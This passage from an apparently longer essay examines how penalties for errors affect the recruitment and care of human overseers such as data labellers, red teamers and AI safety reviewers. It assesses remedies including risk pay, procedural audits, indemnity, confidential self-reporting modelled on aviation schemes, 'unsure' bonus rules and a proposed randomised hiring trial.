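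Employers can check whether extra care would improve their reviewers' work much. Ho and colleagues tried quality bonuses on four tasks and found that they helped only where people who spent longer did better. If reviewers who take their time catch no more faults than those who hurry, fear of a fine probably won't improve their work either.

### Paying people for the risk

The simplest way to keep skilled overseers when mistakes are penalized is to raise everyone's pay by about what the penalty costs the average overseer. In the staffing example, this raised the skilled share above its original level, because skilled reviewers gained more from the raise than they lost to the penalty. This result undermines premise 3, since people who gain overall have no reason to leave.

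Higher pay can also make people more careful. Ho and colleagues gave some proofreaders an extra dollar regardless of how well they did, and these proofreaders found 1.3 more mistakes than those on ordinary pay. But the gain disappeared when the researchers also guaranteed to accept the work. People seem to have worked harder because they had more to lose, so extra pay and the risk of losing it may work best together.

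A labelling company could put all the fines it collects into a fund and share it equally among its reviewers every month. This would cost the company little beyond administration. It would also remove the company's incentive to invent faults, which is otherwise the easiest way for an employer to cheat. A company that keeps the fines can raise pay by $100, then quietly tighten its audits until it has the $100 back.

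A small flat fee could be enough to keep skilled red teamers who otherwise earn nothing unless the model fails. In the earlier example, a safer model reduced an experienced tester's expected pay to $50 a session when she could earn $60 elsewhere. Adding $15 for every session, successful or not, would raise her expected pay to $65 and bring her back.

Extra pay is less effective at offsetting rare, ruinous penalties. If a safety reviewer had a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $2 million, the average cost would be $20,000 a year. But few people would risk bankruptcy for an extra $20,000, and those who would might not be the most careful.

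### Punishing skipped steps instead of bad results

An employer can also penalize overseers for skipping a set procedure, whatever the result. A labeller might have to open every source that a chatbot cites. A safety reviewer might have to run an agreed set of tests, read 50 randomly chosen transcripts from the model, and record anything she left out. If she did all this and still missed a danger, she would not be penalized.

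This undermines premise 2, because a careful person can nearly always avoid the penalty. In the example based on Vinogradov and Shadrina's model, the audit penalized careful work so often that no penalty could keep the practised reviewer both careful and in the job. Suppose checking a record of her steps cuts wrongful penalties from 25 to 2 per cent and still catches 70 per cent of skimpers. A $150 penalty would then be enough to deter skimping, and it would cost a careful reviewer only $3 a week on average. The job would be worth $797 to her, so she would no longer leave for copy-editing, which is worth $760.

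The best evidence that standards matter comes from states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national custom. Frakes and Jena found that care improved substantially where the new standard required better care, on every measure they used, including cancer screening and injuries to mothers in childbirth, and did not get worse where the new standard allowed worse care. Frakes and colleagues compare a damages cap to a change in the fine for speeding, and a new standard of care to a change in the speed limit.

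This supports set procedures only indirectly, because a national custom is much vaguer than a checklist. Some of the improvement may also have come from different doctors moving in, as surgeons did in some counties.

A procedure also does little to reward skill. An expert who finds a danger that no test covers gets no more credit than a colleague who only ran the tests. Procedures go out of date as well, and a safety reviewer could faithfully follow one that new models have learned to pass.

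Overseers can pretend to do the work, for instance by opening 50 transcripts without reading them. The employer could plant a glaring problem in one of them, since anyone who missed it was probably not reading. Red teamers who have to log a certain number of attacks could submit the same attack in slightly different words. Companies can also cheat by writing a procedure so easy that every product passes. The people who write the procedure should therefore not be the ones who want the product released.

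### Fairer scores and a right of appeal

If an employer does penalize errors, it can at least measure them properly. This also targets premise 2.

The employer needs enough audit items to judge each overseer. If it waits for 300 items instead of 100, and allows 15 errors instead of five, then for an overseer who is right 97 per cent of the time, the risk of a sanction at each review falls from 8 to 2 per cent. But at two minutes an item, each overseer spends ten hours on audit items before the first review.

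The employer also has to allow for how hard each overseer's cases are, for example by comparing her errors with the number a typical overseer would make on the same cases. Suppose typical overseers get 2 per cent of easy cases wrong and 15 per cent of hard ones. An overseer who checks 200 easy cases and 100 hard ones should make about 19 errors, so if she makes 14, she is better than average. A colleague who checks 300 easy cases should make about 6, so if he makes 9, he is worse than average, even though he makes fewer errors than she does.

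As New York's surgeons showed, such adjustments can miss differences that only the person doing the work can see. If reviewers rate the difficulty of their own cases, they can also cheat by calling everything hard to excuse their errors. It is safer to give all reviewers audit items drawn at random from the same pool, although they may warn each other about the ones they recognise.

An appeal lets the employer correct its own mistakes. The person who hears it should know the subject but not how the case turned out, since physicians who knew the outcome often disagreed about whether a colleague should have spotted a diagnosis. The employer should also pay for the time a successful appeal takes. Three unpaid hours cost someone on $15 an hour $45, but they cost a lawyer who could earn $400 an hour $1,200, so the lawyer may decide to leave instead of appealing.

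These methods suit labelling best, because a labeller judges hundreds of similar items a week. Red teamers can be compared only if they attack the same version of a model for the same length of time. A safety reviewer may assess four models a year, so collecting enough cases to score her fairly would take decades. Her employer could ask her to find planted flaws in practice assessments, but she might behave differently if she could tell that nothing was at stake.

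### Making the employer pay

Another approach is to hold the organisation liable for an overseer's honest errors. The employer pays any damages and legal costs, or buys insurance to cover them, and decides how to prevent further mistakes. The overseer then has less to fear from staying, which weakens premise 3. This may be the most useful protection for safety reviewers, since the American ruling that made directors harder to sue seemed to attract better recruits.

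Military medicine in the United States offers some evidence of how the threat of lawsuits affects care. Active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue for malpractice. Their families can sue over their own care, as can active-duty patients who go to civilian hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares these groups. It also uses the closure of base hospitals, which sent many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

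*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients on outcomes including deaths and readmissions. The data covered nearly 12 million people, and patients who couldn't sue had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. Much of the extra testing under the threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to have been the medical equivalent of an overseer flagging everything.

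This evidence has several limits. Active-duty patients are healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests. The study also doesn't cover who chose to become a military doctor. Most importantly, these patients couldn't sue the government either, so the law removed the liability instead of moving it to the employer.

Currie and MacLeod, however, found that complications fell when doctors and hospitals became less likely to pay for each other's mistakes. If that was because doctors took more care, a complete indemnity could make overseers less careful, unless the employer watches their work more closely than a court would.

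Indemnity also covers only some of what people fear. Being accused is distressing in itself, and Currie and MacLeod note that any payment made on a doctor's behalf goes into a national database that hospitals can search. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a review of qualitative research, suggests that reducing the risk of lawsuits may achieve little if the wider culture and regulation remain punitive. Indemnity would be of little help to a safety reviewer whose company paid her legal bills and then sacked her.

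A useful contract for a safety reviewer would therefore cover legal costs and rule out dismissal for an honest error, but would not protect concealment or neglect. For labellers, the platform would similarly absorb the loss when a client rejects work done with reasonable care. A company that hires red teamers can authorise their attacks in writing and accept responsibility for any damage, much as the proposed safe harbours would protect outsiders.

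The main risk of abuse is that managers will promise reviewers protection in return for approval. A reviewer with no personal liability may find it easier to sign what her boss puts in front of her. The company's penalty also has to be large enough to matter. If releasing a dangerous product earns $50 million and the largest possible fine is $1 million, moving the liability to the company may leave nobody with a good reason to be careful.

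### Protecting people who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

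The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by setting up a confidential reporting system and asking NASA to run it, so that people wouldn't have to admit mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the incentive to report. The regulator will not fine people who broke a rule, or suspend their certificates, if they meet four conditions:

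1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found the person guilty of a violation in an enforcement action in the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Unless a report concerns a crime or accident, NASA removes the names and the FAA won't use it as evidence. The FAA can investigate if it learns of a violation from someone else, but the reporter can then avoid a fine or suspension by producing NASA's receipt. The FAA can still record the violation, and that finding could make the reporter ineligible for this protection for the next five years.

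This approach could weaken premise 2, because skilled people are probably better at noticing their own mistakes. The practised reviewer from the beginning expected to lose $60 a week for three misses, so she preferred copy-editing. If she could avoid a fine by reporting a miss before anyone else found it, and she caught two of the three, her expected loss would fall to $20. The job would then be worth $780 to her, and she would stay. Her weaker colleague would still lose $120 if he caught two of his eight misses. The employer could also correct four faults that it might otherwise never have found.

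There is no direct evidence that the aviation reporting system keeps skilled people in their jobs. The number of reports shows that people are willing to use it. NASA credits the system with helping to change cockpit rules but acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents it has prevented.

The exclusion of accidents is also a serious limit. An overseer is most afraid of missing something that then does great harm, and the rule does not protect her in that case. A safety reviewer who realises that she skipped a test could report it safely while the model is still behaving well, but not after it has hurt someone. The rule still gives her a strong reason to report quickly.

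Airlines run similar schemes of their own, which can go wrong. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) describes a 2006 case in El Paso, where a mechanic died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots asked for protection within 24 hours, and a committee granted it. The FAA's representative on that committee used to fly for the same airline. The auditors objected that investigators would have looked into a death anyway, so the pilots' report was unlikely to reveal anything new.

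The scheme excluded "intentional disregard for safety", but the guidance did not define this clearly and committee members struggled to apply it. Some committees treated the scheme as an amnesty and thought any corrective action was inappropriate. Many pilots regarded even extra training as punishment. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways stopped taking part because of disputes over corrective action, although some of these schemes later resumed. The auditors also saw airlines report the same problems, with the same proposed remedies, quarter after quarter.

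Air traffic controllers, who are also overseers, have a separate scheme that promises not to punish them for mistakes they report. Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012) reports a government audit's finding that the scheme was collecting plenty of data but not using it effectively to improve safety. A scheme run this way gives up the deterrent effect of penalties for little gain in safety.

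Labellers could abuse protection for self-reported mistakes by rushing through a batch and then reporting every doubtful answer as a possible mistake. To prevent this, the employer could require each report to identify the error and supply the correction. The same protection could cover red teamers if a test accidentally exposed private data or went beyond what they had permission to attack. In both cases, the person has to report the problem before learning that somebody else has found it.

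### Letting overseers say "unsure"

Many honest errors happen because overseers must approve or flag an item even when they don't know which is right. Shah and Zhou's *Double or Nothing* (2014) proposes a payment rule that lets people skip items and gives them a reason to do so only when they are unsure.

Suppose an employer hides three audit items in a batch and adds a bonus to the labeller's basic pay. The bonus starts at $5.12. Each correct answer on an audit item multiplies it by 1.25, "unsure" leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. So three correct answers earn $10, two correct answers and one "unsure" earn $8, and three "unsures" earn $5.12.

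If the labeller is 90 per cent sure of an answer, giving it multiplies her expected bonus by 0.9 × 1.25, or 1.125, so she should answer. If she is only 60 per cent sure, answering multiplies it by 0.75, so she should say "unsure". The break-even point is 80 per cent. An employer can set a different threshold by changing the multiplier for each correct answer to 1 divided by that threshold. For a threshold of 50 per cent, the multiplier is 2. Because the labeller can't tell which items are audit items, she has a reason to be honest about all of them.

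*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) derives the rule in a different way and explains one of its aims, which is that anyone who answers every audit item they attempt incorrectly should receive no payment for those items.

The rule weakens premise 2 because skilled overseers with hard cases lose nothing by admitting doubt. It also pays skilled overseers more than unskilled ones. Someone who is 97 per cent sure of each answer, and right that often, can expect $9.13. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time does best by saying "unsure" to everything, which pays $5.12. If he wrongly believes he is an expert and answers all three, he can expect only $3.43. But the lower pay won't deter him from applying if he doesn't know how bad he is.

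Wiping out the whole bonus for one mistake is harsh, and it becomes harsher as the number of audit items grows. A labeller who is right 97 per cent of the time and answers every item has a 26 per cent chance of losing the whole bonus with ten audit items, and a 95 per cent chance with 100. Although more audit items make an average score fairer, they make this bonus depend more on luck, so an employer should use only a few at a time.

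Shah and Zhou also give a gentler version with several levels of confidence. For example, an employer could let labellers choose between "certain", "fairly sure" and "unsure":

| Answer | If right, the bonus is multiplied by | If wrong, the bonus is multiplied by | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.33 | 0 | More than 90% sure |
| Fairly sure | 1.27 | 0.6 | 60% to 90% sure |
| Unsure | 1 | 1 | Less than 60% sure |

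A labeller who says she is fairly sure and turns out to be wrong keeps 60 per cent of her bonus.

When labellers skip items by marking them as unsure, the employer has to pay someone else to judge those items. Labellers who are content with the starting bonus can also abuse the rule by marking everything as unsure without reading it. The employer could set a low starting bonus, or limit how often people can skip easy items.

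The payment rule needs known answers, so it won't work for most safety reviews. But a reviewer could have the right to record "unsure", which would delay the release while a second reviewer decides. Otherwise a company in a hurry could treat doubt as approval. Red teamers could mark a finding as a possible flaw without losing reputation if it turned out not to be one. The company could ask for steps to reproduce each finding, to discourage people from reporting every oddity they see.

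### A trial with three kinds of job offer

An organisation could test directly whether its penalties drive away skilled people. A labelling company, for example, could invite people to take a paid test of their accuracy without mentioning any penalty. It would then offer everyone who finished the test the same job at the same basic pay, on terms chosen at random:

| Group | What the offer says | What happens to those who accept |
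|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No deductions for errors | No deductions |
| Penalty | $10 off for each error | $10 off for each error |
| Penalty dropped | $10 off for each error | The company cancels the deductions before work starts |

Because the company tests everyone beforehand, it knows how skilled the people who decline its offer are. If the penalty drives away the skilled, those who accept an offer with deductions will have lower test scores than those who accept one without. This is a more direct check than comparing applicants' pass rates before and after a change in pay.

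The "penalty dropped" group separates the penalty's effect on who accepts the offer from its effect on effort, both of which can change later accuracy. Its members accepted the same offer as the "penalty" group but work under the same terms as the "no penalty" group. Any difference in accuracy from the "no penalty" group should therefore come from who accepted, and any difference from the "penalty" group should come from effort. Comparing the "penalty" group with the "no penalty" group gives the overall effect on accuracy, which premise 4 is about.

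People might work harder out of gratitude when the company cancels the deductions. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment on the freelancing site oDesk in which workers hired at $3 an hour, then unexpectedly raised to $4, did better than workers offered $4 from the start. They found no such effect in their own experiments on Mechanical Turk. Gratitude would probably fade, so the company could check for this effect by following people for several months. It should never impose a penalty on people who accepted a job without one.

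To measure accuracy fairly, the company should give all three groups a random selection of the same cases and count missed faults and false alarms separately. Otherwise, the penalty group could look better just by flagging everything. The company should also record how often people skip hard cases, who leaves within six months, and what each person could earn elsewhere, which would test premise 1.

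In the staffing example, the penalty cut the skilled share of willing reviewers from 37 to 28 per cent. For the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop that large, the company would need about 430 people to accept in each group. A large labelling platform could manage this in a few weeks, and could add a fourth group with both the penalty and higher pay.

No AI company hires hundreds of safety reviewers at once, so several companies could pool their recruitment, or a researcher could send qualified people real vacancies with different liability terms and see who applies. To measure skill, they could ask applicants to find flaws planted in an old safety assessment. A few dozen applicants would give only rough results, but these could still reveal a very large effect, such as nearly all the best candidates withdrawing when they read that they would be personally liable.
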